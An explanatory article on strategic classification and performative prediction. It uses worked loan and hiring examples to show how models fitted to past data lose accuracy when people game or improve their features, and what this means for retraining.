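# Why a model fitted to past data can lose accuracy once people respond to it, and what this means for retraining

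## What does it mean to fit a model to past data, and for people to respond to it?

A predictive model is a rule that uses the known facts about a case to forecast something unknown. Banks use such models to forecast whether an applicant will repay a loan, and insurers use them to forecast claims. In machine learning, the developer starts with a large family of candidate rules and keeps the one that would have made the smallest errors on past cases with known outcomes. This works well while new cases resemble the old ones. But when a forecast decides who gets a loan, applicants have a reason to change the facts that go into it, so the bank's use of the model can make next year's applicants different from last year's. Two overlapping research fields, strategic classification and performative prediction, study the consequences.

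### Fitting a rule to past loans

Suppose a bank forecasts whether an applicant will repay a loan from one number, the balance in the applicant's account on the day of the application. The balance, in thousands of dollars, is a *feature*, x. The *outcome*, y, is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if the borrower defaults. Real lenders use many features, which makes x a list of numbers, but one feature is enough to explain the ideas. Suppose also that the bank used to lend to everyone who applied, so its records are a fair sample of its applicants.

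The bank considers rules of the form f(x) = a + θx. Here a is the forecast for an empty account, and the weight θ is the rise in the forecast for each extra thousand dollars. (In general formulas θ stands for all of a model's parameters, a included.) To compare rules the bank needs a *loss*, a number for how bad a forecast turned out to be. A common choice is the squared loss, (y − f(x))². A forecast of 0.7 then costs 0.09 if the borrower repays and 0.49 if the borrower defaults. The *risk* of a model is its expected loss over a whole population:

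Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

D is the joint distribution of features and outcomes, that is, how often each combination of balance and repayment occurs. The bank cannot compute this risk, because it has records on n borrowers and not on the whole population. So it computes the average loss on the records and picks the parameters that make this average smallest:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

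This is called *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. Suppose half of the past borrowers with empty accounts repaid, and the repayment rate rose by five percentage points with each additional $1,000 in the account, up to 90% at $8,000, the highest balance on file. Given enough records, ERM will return roughly a = 0.5 and θ = 0.05.

That calculation uses only past records. To expect the rule with the lowest error on those records to also have the lowest error on next year's applicants, the bank has to assume that both groups come from the same distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual form of this assumption, which is that the pairs (x, y) are independent draws from one fixed distribution D. If that holds, and the sample is large relative to the richness of the family of rules, then the average loss on the sample is close to the risk for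 every rule in the family at once. The rule with the lowest average loss on the records will therefore perform almost as well on the population as the best rule in the family.

The assumption can fail in different ways, and it helps to split the joint distribution into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x).

The first factor, p(x), describes how common each balance is among applicants. The second, p(y|x), describes how likely each outcome is for people with a given balance; in the example, the probability of repayment at balance x is 0.5 + 0.05x. Either factor can change without the other. If the bank opens a branch in a richer district, p(x) shifts toward higher balances, while p(y|x) may well stay the same. Statisticians call this a *covariate shift* ("covariate" is another word for feature). In a recession, the balances might stay the same while fewer people repay at each of them, which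 changes p(y|x). This second kind of change is more of a problem for the bank because, under squared loss, the best forecast at a given balance is the share of people with that balance who repay, so the best forecast changes too.

### How an applicant responds

Suppose the bank starts using its rule and applicants learn what it is. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game with two moves. The bank commits to a rule, and the applicant, who knows the rule, then decides whether to change their features before applying. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game, with the bank as leader and the applicant as follower.

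An applicant who starts at x can move to any x′, at a cost c(x, x′) in money or effort. The *best response* is the x′ that maximises

gain from the prediction at x′ − c(x, x′).

Results depend a good deal on the choice of these two functions. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a review of the field, identifies two main versions of the gain: the applicant either values every extra point of the score or only wants to clear a threshold.

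The first version has a simple solution when the score is linear. Let the gain be θx′ (the constant a drops out, as it is the same whatever the applicant does) and let the cost be (x′ − x)²/(2k). The number k measures how easily the feature moves: a large k means cheap changes. The applicant maximises

θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2k).

Setting the derivative with respect to x′ to zero gives θ − (x′ − x)/k = 0, and therefore

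x′ = x + kθ.

The second derivative, −1/k, is negative, so this is a maximum. The first dollars cost almost nothing to add, but each further dollar costs more than the last, and the applicant stops where another dollar costs as much as it adds to the score. With θ = 0.05 and k = 40, every applicant adds 40 × 0.05 = 2, or $2,000. This amount doesn't depend on the starting balance, so rich and poor applicants add the same amount. If the bank doubles the weight on the balance, applicants add twice as much.

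The same formula applies with several features, and each feature moves in proportion to its own weight. Perdomo and colleagues use this response in a simulation of credit scoring, with the sign reversed because their score is the probability of default, which applicants want to be low. Features such as age stay fixed. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) contains a similar formula for senders of spam. With a quadratic cost, the senders also shift each message along the filter's weights, but the distance can differ between messages.

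A threshold produces a different pattern. Suppose the bank approves everyone with a balance of at least $5,000, and that approval is worth 0.05 to the applicant in the units of the cost. Raising a balance by d thousand dollars costs d²/80, which is less than 0.05 as long as d is below 2. Applicants with between $3,000 and $5,000 therefore move up to exactly $5,000, and nobody else moves. Those with more already qualify, and for those with less, the move would cost more than approval is worth. Hardt and colleagues work with this all-or-nothing gain. In their notation, rejection counts as −1 and acceptance as +1, so a person gains 2 by being accepted and moves only if they can reach an accepted position at a cost below 2.

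Both calculations assume that the applicant knows the rule and weighs it exactly against the cost. Podimata notes that people seldom have full information about the rules used to decide their cases, so how closely real behaviour follows the formula has to be measured.

### Gaming and improvement

The formula x′ = x + kθ gives the new balance but not the effect on repayment. An applicant could borrow $2,000 from a brother for the day of the application and return it the day after. This is *gaming*, which changes the feature but not the outcome. The applicant could instead save $2,000 by spending less for half a year, and those savings may cover a bad month later. If the change in the feature also changes the outcome, it is *improvement*. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) illustrates the difference with car insurance. A driver who fits safety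 features lowers both the predicted and the true chance of a claim, while a driver who picks a car in a different colour may lower only the predicted chance.

Podimata divides features into causal ones and proxies. Opening more credit cards, her example of changing a proxy, does not make someone more creditworthy. The account balance does not fit neatly into either group, because the same increase can come from gaming or from improvement.

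For the bank, the two cases differ in which factors of the distribution change. Suppose everyone adds $2,000 to their balance by borrowing from relatives. Then p(x) shifts toward higher balances, and p(y|x) changes too. An applicant who shows $4,000 has only $2,000 of their own and repays with probability 0.6, whereas the old records gave 0.7. The bank's forecast is now 0.1 too high at every balance. If everyone instead adds $2,000 of real savings, and savings cause people to repay, an applicant who moves from $2,000 to $4,000 does repay with probability 0.7. Only p(x) has changed, and the old forecasts are still correct at each balance.

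Kühne and colleagues give the general condition. If the model uses exactly the direct causes of the outcome, and people can affect the outcome only through the features, then p(y|x) stays the same whatever people do, so they can cause only a covariate shift. The condition fails if, for example, thrifty people both save more and repay more reliably, and the bank has no measure of thrift. Thrift is then an *unmeasured confounder*, an unobserved variable that affects both a feature and the outcome. Part of the link between balance and repayment in the records comes from thrift, so someone who saves $2,000 only to please the bank will gain less in reliability than the bank would predict from the records, even if the saving is real.

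### The distribution that a model brings about

The population now depends on the bank's rule. Perdomo and colleagues express this with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which assigns to each model θ the joint distribution of features and outcomes that arises after the bank deploys it. The distribution for a given model is its *induced distribution*. To model gaming, they draw a person (x, y) from the original population, compute that person's best response x′ to the model, and record (x′, y). The outcome y stays the same because gaming changes only the features. Modeling improvement would also require drawing a new y.

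Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the map has no memory. This is a simplification, because it means the same model always brings about the same distribution, whichever model the bank used before and however long applicants have had to adjust. The bank generally does not know the map, and sees the distribution for a model only once that model is in use.

The sensible measure of a model is then its *performative risk*, the expected loss on the distribution that it induces itself:

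PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

θ enters twice, once through the forecasts and once through the population. Writing D₀ for the population behind the old records, one can split the performative risk, following Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D₀) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D₀)].

ERM tries to minimize the first part. The second part, the change in risk caused by the response, can't be estimated from the old records alone. Both are easy to calculate in the bank example. If balances were spread evenly between zero and $8,000, the fitted rule would have a risk of about 0.197 on the old population, all of it because nobody can foresee exactly who will default. When every applicant raises their balance by $2,000 to game the rule, each forecast rises by 0.1 with no change in repayment. This adds 0.1² = 0.01, for a performative risk of about 0.207. A model is *performatively optimal*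 if it has the lowest possible performative risk, and *performatively stable* if refitting on the data it induces would return the same model. A model can have one property without the other.

The definition of D(θ) does not require applicants to act strategically, or even to know that a model exists. The bank may charge people with a poor score a higher interest rate, and the higher rate may push some of them into default. In that case p(y|x) changes even though no one has changed a feature. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a navigation service that tells drivers which road is fastest after a concert. So many drivers take that road that it jams and is no longer the fastest, although they only want to get home and are not trying to influence the forecast. In other cases the institution wants the response. Some American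 school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and when a pupil graduates because of that help, the prediction turns out to be wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists met the problem long before computer scientists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority changes the activity it predicts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Two better-known statements of the problem date from the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control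 purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives this as the original wording. The economist Robert Lucas gave a reason in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. A relation estimated under one policy reflects what people found worthwhile under that policy, and a new policy changes both their behaviour and the relation. For example, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment found in past data may disappear once a government tries to exploit it.

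In machine learning, the idea first took hold in settings with an obvious opponent, such as spam filtering. In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model, the filter's designer moves first and the spammers respond. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) places it among the first models with this order of moves. Hardt and colleagues applied the approach to ordinary people facing decisions about school places or jobs. In their opening example, a school predicts a child's success from the number of books in the parents' home, and parents respond by buying books that nobody reads. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues dropped the requirement of a known cost function, which made strategic classification a special case of performative prediction. They also asked what happens when an institution keeps retraining its model on data that the model has helped to produce. Goodhart himself has since returned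 to the subject in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which analyses regressions fitted to clean data whose features people later manipulate at a known cost.

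## How does the best model on past data become a worse one after people respond?

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the old records. If borrowers with more savings repaid more often, the model gives savings a positive weight, regardless of why the two were correlated. This is sensible for the old population, since anything correlated with repayment helps to forecast it. The trouble starts when applicants learn the weights, because they can then work out which changes raise their score most easily.

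*Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lender whose score has a weight of 5 on savings and −10 on debt. An applicant with $20,000 in savings and $40,000 of debt uses all the savings to pay down the debt. If the weights apply per thousand dollars, the applicant loses 100 points for the savings and gains 200 for the debt, though their net worth does not change. The old records may well include people with no savings and $20,000 of debt, but those people did not empty an account to raise their score, and they may repay at a different rate from applicants who did.

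Which features applicants change depends on each feature's cost as well as its weight. With the quadratic cost used earlier, they change every changeable feature a little. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that each feature has a constant price per unit. Applicants then put all their effort into the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price. They would choose a feature with a weight of 2 that costs $10 a unit over one with a weight of 5 that costs $50, so a feature with only a modest correlation in the old data can receive all the effort.

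The lender then applies the model to people who have already adapted to it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) explains that ordinary training does not account for this adaptation. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) ranks the candidate models by their error on the old population, but their ranking on the new population can be quite different.

In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) simulated borrowers' responses to two models, using a public data set. On unmodified records, an ordinary neural network was right in 73.6% of cases and a linear model in 59.0%. After simulated best responses, both were right in about 50%, so the network lost the lead it had gained by using more of the patterns in the old data.

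### One hundred applicants

An example with a single feature shows where the errors come from. One hundred applicants each have a different whole-number score from 0 to 99. Those with an original score of 50 or more will repay, and the others will default. The lender accepts everyone at or above a cut-off, and its risk is the share of applicants it misjudges, either by accepting a defaulter or by rejecting someone who would repay. A cut-off of 50 makes no errors and any other whole-number cut-off makes some, so ERM picks 50.

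Now the applicants learn the cut-off. They are willing to raise their scores by up to 20 points to be accepted, but this is gaming and has no effect on repayment. Applicants with scores from 30 to 49 therefore move to 50. Those below 30 are too far away, and those at 50 or above have no reason to move. The lender accepts 70 people, 20 of whom default, so its error rises from zero to 20%.

A cut-off of 70 would have produced a different population:

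| Original score | Applicants | Repay? | Response to a cut-off of 50 | Response to a cut-off of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 30 | No | Stay, rejected | Stay, rejected |
| 30–49 | 20 | No | Move to 50, accepted | Stay, rejected |
| 50–69 | 20 | Yes | Stay, accepted | Move to 70, accepted |
| 70–99 | 30 | Yes | Stay, accepted | Stay, accepted |

With the higher cut-off, the only people who game their scores are the 20 who would repay anyway. The highest-scoring defaulter, at 49, would need 21 more points and doesn't try. The lender accepts exactly the 50 people who repay and makes no errors. But on the old data the same cut-off would have wrongly rejected 20 people, so ERM would never have chosen it.

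The pattern holds for other cut-offs too. On the old data, a cut-off of c misjudges |c − 50| of the hundred applicants. After people respond to it, any cut-off c from 20 to 99 misjudges |c − 70|. The error curve has moved 20 points to the right, so its lowest point is now at 70 instead of 50. Shrivastava and colleagues prove the general version for linear rules: if the lender raises the cut-off by the most that applicants would raise their scores to be accepted, every applicant gets the same decision as before anyone responded. The lender's error returns to its earlier level, but the 20 people with scores from 50 to 69 now have to raise their scores to be accepted, which they didn't have to do before.

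Such a complete repair is not always possible. In *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) construct populations in which a sufficiently flexible rule makes no errors on the old data, but no rule does well after people respond. In their one-dimensional example, every borrower who repays has one defaulter just to the left and another just to the right. At least one of these defaulters can reach any point the repayer can reach. Any rule that accepts the repayer therefore also accepts at least one defaulter, and the lender can do no better than reject everybody, which is the right decision for two borrowers out of three.

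### Lower accuracy is not the same as a better alternative

After people respond to a model, its accuracy may fall, and it may no longer be the best model available. Either can happen without the other, though people often conflate the two.

To tell them apart, we can look at the lender's data after applicants have responded to the cut-off of 50. Thirty people have scores from 0 to 29 and default. Twenty-one people have a score of exactly 50, and 20 of them default. Forty-nine people have scores from 51 to 99 and repay. On these data, a cut-off of 51 makes one error, which is to reject the honest applicant who had 50 points all along. No rule based on the score alone can do better, because it must treat all 21 people at 50 the same way.

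Write L(D) for the lowest risk that any model in the class can achieve on a distribution D. Let θ̂ be the model with the lowest risk on the old population D₀, so that Risk(θ̂, D₀) = L(D₀). The rise in risk after deployment is then

Risk(θ̂, D(θ̂)) − Risk(θ̂, D₀) = [L(D(θ̂)) − L(D₀)] + [Risk(θ̂, D(θ̂)) − L(D(θ̂))].

The first bracket is the *change in the lowest achievable risk*. It is positive if the new population is harder to predict than the old one and negative if it is easier. The second bracket is the deployed model's *excess risk* over the best model for the new population, which can't be negative. In the example, the first bracket accounts for 1 of the 20 percentage points of increase and the second for 19. The first part is as large as 1 point only because scores are whole numbers. If the lender recorded scores in fine fractions, a cut-off just above 50 would catch nearly all the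 gaming, and almost all of the 20 points would be excess.

The bank from the previous section, whose applicants all padded their balances with $2,000 of borrowed money, lost accuracy only because its excess risk rose. Subtracting 0.1 from every forecast would bring its risk back to the old level, so the lowest achievable risk hasn't changed.

Accuracy can also fall while the model remains the best one for the new data. Suppose now that each of the hundred applicants repays with probability s/100, where s is their score, and that raising the score is real improvement, so a person who moves from 30 to 50 then repays with probability 0.5. On the old data, a cut-off of 50 is still the best choice, with an expected error of 25.0%. After the response, the 20 people who had scores from 30 to 49 all have a score of 50. The lender used to reject them and was wrong about 39.5% of them on average. Now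 it accepts them and is wrong about 50% of them on average, which raises the total error to 27.1%. No other cut-off does better on these data, because rejecting the people at 50 would be wrong just as often, so the excess is zero.

A model can also become more accurate once people respond to it, yet no longer be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a forecast that partly fulfils itself, and the following example puts numbers into their formula. A bank serves two groups of borrowers, of whom 70% and 30% repay, and it forecasts exactly these rates. Its expected squared loss is 0.21. The group with the higher forecast gets cheaper loans, which raises its repayment rate to 75%, while more expensive loans lower the other group's rate to 25%. The loss of the unchanged forecasts falls to 0.19 because the outcomes have become easier to predict, but forecasts of 75% and 25% would now have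 a loss of 0.1875.

An institution that tracks only its model's error rate will therefore miss some of these cases and misread others. Refitting on the new data could remove at most the excess error, and only until people respond to the refitted model.

### Why more old data does not help

Collecting more data is a common remedy when a model does badly on new cases, but more old records only reduce sampling error. They bring each model's average loss closer to Risk(θ, D₀), while the lender needs to know Risk(θ, D(θ)). A million old records would again give a cut-off of 50, with more certainty, and a fifth of all decisions would still be wrong after people respond. Testing the model on held-out old records has the same limitation, because those records also come from the old population. In the example, such a test would show an error of zero.

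Kühne and colleagues separated the two problems in simulations with five features, two of which people could shift up to a set limit. In the linear version, they used the exact regression formulas for the old population, which is equivalent to having infinitely many records. The five-feature model predicted well when the limit was small, but its error rose sharply as the limit grew. In a non-linear version, they fitted neural networks to samples of 1,000, 4,000 and 50,000 records. The five-feature model remained sensitive to the shifts even with the larger samples.

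Larger samples did help the models in the same simulation that used only features whose relation to the outcome people could not alter. These models also lost some accuracy, partly because people could move to feature values where the fitted curve was a poor estimate of the true one. With more records, the fitted curve got closer to the true curve and these models became steadier. Extra data from before deployment therefore help if the old relation still holds for people who have moved, but if the response changes the relation itself, they only improve the estimate of a relation that no longer applies.

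### How this differs from ordinary drift

Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession. Machine learning researchers call such changes *drift*, and they usually assume that the new distribution would have arisen whichever model the institution had chosen. Chen and colleagues point out that when people respond to the model, deploying it causes the new distribution.

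This matters most when the lender compares cut-offs. Under ordinary drift there is one new population, so the lender can test every cut-off on the latest data. Suppose it does this with the data that arose under the cut-off of 50. A cut-off of 70 would reject the honest applicant at 50 and the 19 people with scores from 51 to 69, all of whom repay. That is 20 errors, the same number as the cut-off of 50 makes. The cut-off of 70 also made 20 errors on the original data. It looks poor on both data sets, but it would make no errors if the lender used it, because applicants would then respond to 70 instead of 50.

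"The best available model" can therefore mean either the best model for the population that the current model has produced, which is the comparison behind the excess, or the model that does best when each candidate model is tested on the distribution it induces, which is the performatively optimal model. For the hundred applicants, a cut-off of 51 is best in the first sense and 70 in the second. Chen and colleagues use the second comparison. In every simulation they ran, across four data sets, the best model for the old data had a higher error on its own induced distribution than the best competitor had on its own.

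The same dependence gets in the way of a standard correction for covariate shift. If only the mix of feature values changes, a statistician can weight each old record by how much more common its features have become, w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), and refit. When people respond to the model, the weights depend on the model. Chen and colleagues write the risk of a model h on its induced distribution as

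Risk(h, D(h)) = E[w_h(x) · ℓ(h; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D₀.

Each candidate model h has its own weights w_h, and the lender can't determine them from data collected under a different model. To estimate them, it has to deploy h or assume something about how people will respond.

The two kinds of change also differ in timing. Drift can continue as long as the world keeps changing, so a model that nobody updates may get a little worse every year. The distribution map stays fixed, so a lender that keeps its cut-off at 50 loses 20 points of accuracy once and then faces the same population every year. Real lenders probably face both kinds of change at once, and they can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which one caused it.

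### When the response does no harm

The error in the example depends on how many people score just below the cut-off and how far they would raise their scores to be accepted. If nobody had scored between 30 and 49, no defaulter could have reached 50, and the original rule would still make no errors. If people were willing to raise their scores by at most 5 points, the error would be 5%.

Gaming is also harmless if it makes no decision worse. At a cut-off of 70, a fifth of applicants inflate their scores, but the lender still judges everyone correctly.

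Real improvement can prevent this loss of accuracy. Suppose again that everyone with 50 points or more repays for certain, and that people who work their way up to 50 become reliable borrowers. The cut-off of 50 then makes no errors after the response, and 70 people repay instead of 50. If a higher score only makes repayment more likely, the old cut-off can become less accurate even when people really improve, as the rise in error from 25.0% to 27.1% showed. A higher cut-off can reduce the error. With a cut-off of 70, the people who had between 50 and 69 points improve until they repay with probability 0.7, and the overall error falls to 22.9%, below the lowest error possible on the old data. Shrivastava and colleagues show that when a higher score always means a higher chance of repayment, the best cut-off under real improvement is never below the old one.

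Even pure gaming can raise accuracy. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld note that this can happen when no available rule fits the old data perfectly and the people who move are those the model wrongly rejected. Suppose people with scores from 30 to 89 repay, but the lender's rules can accept only a band of 20 consecutive scores. The band from 50 to 69 is as good as any on the old data, and it wrongly rejects 40 people. If everyone can shift their score by 20 points in either direction, all 40 move into the band and the errors disappear. A lender that could use any rule would not benefit, because it would have accepted those people from the start.

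## Can this happen when every relevant variable is measured?

A model can lose accuracy after deployment even when the records contain every variable that matters. People often suspect that the developer left something out of the data, and sometimes they are right. For example, the bank whose applicants borrowed $2,000 from relatives had no record of where the money came from.

Here, measuring every relevant variable means that the records include every variable that affects two or more of the others by separate routes. The rest is noise, made up of independent influences that each directly affect only one variable. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) makes this assumption and gives an example from hiring. A software company notices that applicants who contribute more to open-source projects are better engineers. Contributing may build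 skill, or skilled people may like to contribute. If the relation is linear and both variables are normally distributed, both explanations fit the records equally well, and empirical risk minimization (ERM) returns the same rule either way. But once applicants know the rule and contribute more to get hired, their skill rises only if contributing builds skill.

ERM uses the company's records to estimate E[y | x], the average outcome among people who happen to have the feature value x. Once applicants respond to the model, E[y | do(x)] also matters. This is the average outcome if people's feature were set to x, whatever it would otherwise have been. The two quantities can differ even with complete data. Even when they are equal, ERM can go wrong if the company considers only models with the wrong functional form.

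### A feature that is an effect of the outcome

Suppose the company predicts engineering skill, Y, from the training an applicant has already completed, C, and from open-source contributions, P. All three are measured relative to the average applicant, and they are related as follows:

Y = C + e₁ 
P = Y + e₂

C, e₁ and e₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Training raises skill, and skill leads people to contribute, but contributing does not affect skill. The noise e₁ stands for everything else that makes someone a good engineer, and e₂ for everything else that leads people to contribute, such as free time. There is no hidden common cause, because e₁ affects P only through Y. Miller and colleagues use the same three-variable structure in one of their examples.

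If the company used training alone, its best forecast would be C, and its expected squared error would be the variance of e₁, which is 1. Contributions help because P − C = e₁ + e₂, which is a noisy measurement of e₁. The two noises have the same variance, so the best linear guess at e₁ is half of P − C. Adding this to C gives the forecast that ERM finds with enough records:

f(C, P) = C + (P − C)/2 = (C + P)/2.

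Its error is (e₁ − e₂)/2, which has variance 0.5. Using contributions therefore halves the error.

Now the applicants learn the rule. They can't change their past training, but they can contribute more. With the quadratic cost from the bank example and k = 4, each of them adds kθ = 4 × 0.5 = 2 to P. If nothing else changes, every forecast rises by 1 while skill stays the same, and the expected squared error becomes

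0.5 + 1² = 1.5.

The rule's error used to be half that of a forecast from training alone, and now it is 1.5 times that forecast's error. In general, if everyone adds s to P, the rule's error is 0.5 + s²/4, so once s exceeds about 1.4, the company would forecast more accurately by ignoring contributions.

In the records, applicants with the same training and one more unit of P had half a unit more skill on average, and ERM estimated this correlation correctly. But raising P does not raise skill, so E[Y | C, P] is (C + P)/2 while E[Y | C, do(P)] is C. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) proves a general version of this result for linear models. If the changes people make are uncorrelated with their original features, the risk after the response is the risk on the original population plus the expected squared error in predicting the effect of those changes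 on the outcome. Here the rule predicts that two extra units of P add 1 to skill, but they add nothing, and this error accounts for the whole increase in risk.

The condition that nothing else changes matters. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based only on an effect of the outcome can still lead people to improve, if changing the effect and a cause together is easier than changing the effect alone. Suppose applicants could still take courses, and the easiest way to add 2 to P was to take one that also added 1 to C. Skill would then rise by 1 and the forecast by 1.5, so the error would be only 0.5 + 0.5² = 0.75. Whether people improve therefore depends on which action is easiest for them, as well as on the causal structure, which determines what each action does to the outcome.

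Lenders in developing countries use similar rules when they score borrowers by how they use their phones. Phone use can reveal income, though making more calls is unlikely to raise it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya and paid some of them to change particular habits, for example by making more outgoing calls in a week. From the responses they estimated how hard each habit is to change. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, texts were easier than calls, and average talk time was easier than its standard deviation. A lender that chooses features only for their correlation with income ignores these differences.

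If everyone adds the same amount to P, the company can easily correct its forecasts by subtracting 1 from each. The new rule, (C + P)/2 − 1, brings the error back to 0.5. Under this linear response, the amount applicants add depends on the weight of P and not on the intercept, so they will keep adding 2 and the new rule will stay correct. The applicants still have to do the extra work of contributing more, but the company has lost no information about their skill.

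### When people with different outcomes end up looking the same

A new intercept is no longer enough if some people change their features more than others. Suppose half of the applicants add 4 to P and the other half add nothing, and that which half an applicant is in is unrelated to training, skill or the other noise. The average increase is still 2. The original rule now has an error of 2.5, and the new intercept only reduces it to 1.5. Refitting the weights as well gives (5C + P − 2)/6 as the best linear rule for these data, with an error of about 0.83, still well above the original 0.5.

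The rest of the loss remains because an applicant with a high P may now be skilled or may have added 4. A more flexible model could recover part of this loss, since someone with little training and a very high P has usually added 4. It still couldn't sort everyone correctly, because the two groups overlap.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, give the general formula. They consider features that correlate with the outcome without affecting it. For any feature value x′ that occurs after the response, take the set of all original values x from which people move to x′, including x′ itself if the people there stay. The probability of an outcome at x′ is then a weighted average of the old probabilities:

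p_new(y | x′) = Σ [p(x)/p_new(x′)] · p(y | x), summed over the original values x in that set.

For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. The formula holds because people who move keep their old outcomes. Among the hundred loan applicants from the previous section, for example, the probability of repayment at a score of 50 drops from 1 to 1/21 once 20 defaulters move there. Gaming therefore changes p(y|x) as well as p(x), so it is not covariate shift as usually defined.

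Economists call it *pooling* when different people end up with the same observed features. More data cannot undo it, because even with a million new records, the lender could not tell which of the people at 50 will repay. But Horowitz and Rosenfeld point out that a lender that knows the original distribution and how people respond can work out the best rule for these features without seeing any new outcomes. Every quantity on the right-hand side of the formula comes from the old records and the response.

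Pooling does not occur when each new feature value could have come from only one old value. If everyone adds 2 to P, an applicant who now has 5 must have had 3, and the company can subtract 2. A cut-off causes pooling even when everyone is equally good at gaming, because everyone who changes their value stops at the cut-off.

With a linear rule, it is differences between people that cause the trouble. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write the observed feature as

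x = η + mβγ.

Here η is what the person would do without any incentive, which is what the decision-maker wants to know. β is the weight the rule gives the feature, m is how easily people in general can change it, and γ is the individual's gaming ability. If γ is the same for everyone, x is η plus a constant. If γ varies, the decision-maker sees only the sum and can't tell how much of a high x is due to gaming. When gaming ability is unrelated to η, gaming adds noise with variance m²β²Var(γ), so doubling the weight on a feature quadruples that variance.

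Frankel and Kartik split the decision-maker's loss into the error that remains with the best possible use of x and the additional error from using x badly. If the decision-maker can choose any function of x, these correspond to the lowest achievable risk and the excess risk from the previous section. In the hiring example with uneven changes, a new linear rule removes the excess relative to other linear rules. The remaining increase, from 0.5 to 0.83, comes from the extra noise in P.

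Uneven gaming can also add information if the people who find it easiest have the best outcomes. Frankel and Kartik trace this idea to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling, and Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that manipulation can sometimes improve predictions. Suppose skilled engineers find it so much easier to contribute that each applicant adds 4 + Y. Then P becomes 2Y + 4 + e₂, so skill counts for twice as much relative to the noise. The original rule now has an error of 4.5, mostly because its forecasts are too high. A rule refitted to these data has an error of only 0.2, lower than any rule could achieve before people responded.

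### A true cause and a model of the wrong shape

Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that if the company's model uses only features that affect the outcome, and these are independent of all the outcome's unobserved causes, people's responses still cause a covariate shift, but no other kind of shift.

To see why, suppose repayment depends on savings and on luck, such as whether the borrower falls ill, and that luck is independent of savings. The repayment rate among people with $4,000 is an average over borrowers with good and bad luck. People with $2,000 have the same mix of luck. If they save another $2,000, they bring this mix with them, so the newcomers repay at the same rate as those who had $4,000 all along. In symbols, with u for the unobserved causes,

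p_new(y | x) = Σ p(u) · p(y | x, u) = p(y | x).

The argument also requires people's responses to depend only on their measured features, as they do in Horowitz and Rosenfeld's model. If borrowers who expected to lose their jobs saved the most, the newcomers at $4,000 would be less likely to repay than the people already there, and the repayment rate at that level would fall.

But even a pure covariate shift can make the ERM model a poor choice. Let x be how much someone practises, on a scale where the records run evenly from 0 to 1, and let their later performance be y = x², with no noise and no other variable. The company considers only straight lines, none of which equals x², so its class of models is *misspecified*, meaning that it doesn't contain the true relation.

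The best line for the old population has slope Cov(x, x²)/Var(x) = (1/12)/(1/12) = 1, and ERM finds

f(x) = x − 1/6.

The line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. These errors are small, and the expected squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056.

Suppose people respond with k = 0.25. The slope is 1, so everyone raises their practice by 0.25, and their performance really does rise, to (x + 0.25)². Nobody is gaming. The expected squared error of the old line is now

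1/180 + k²/3 + k⁴ = 0.0056 + 0.0208 + 0.0039 = 0.0303,

which is more than five times as high as before. The two added terms are the squared error in predicting what the extra practice does. The line predicts that everyone gains 0.25, but a person who started at 0 gains only about 0.06 and one who started at 1 gains about 0.56.

The line 1.5x − 0.479 fits the new population with an error of 1/180, the same error the old line had on the old population, so the whole increase is excess risk. But if the company deployed this steeper line, people would have a reason to add 0.375 instead of 0.25, so it is the best line only for the population that the first line produced.

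The reason that p(x) matters here is that a straight line has to balance its errors in one place against its errors in another. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows what happens without this restriction. Under squared loss, the risk is a weighted sum of the errors at each feature value:

Risk(f) = Σ p(x) · E[(f(x) − y)² | x].

If the developer can choose f(x) separately for each x, the best choice is the average outcome at that x. Changing the weight p(x) doesn't change this choice, as long as the weight is above zero before and after. But a line has only one slope and one intercept for all values of x. When more people have high values of x, errors there count for more, so the best line changes. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) defines the best linear approximation in the same way, relative to the feature distribution on which the model will be used.

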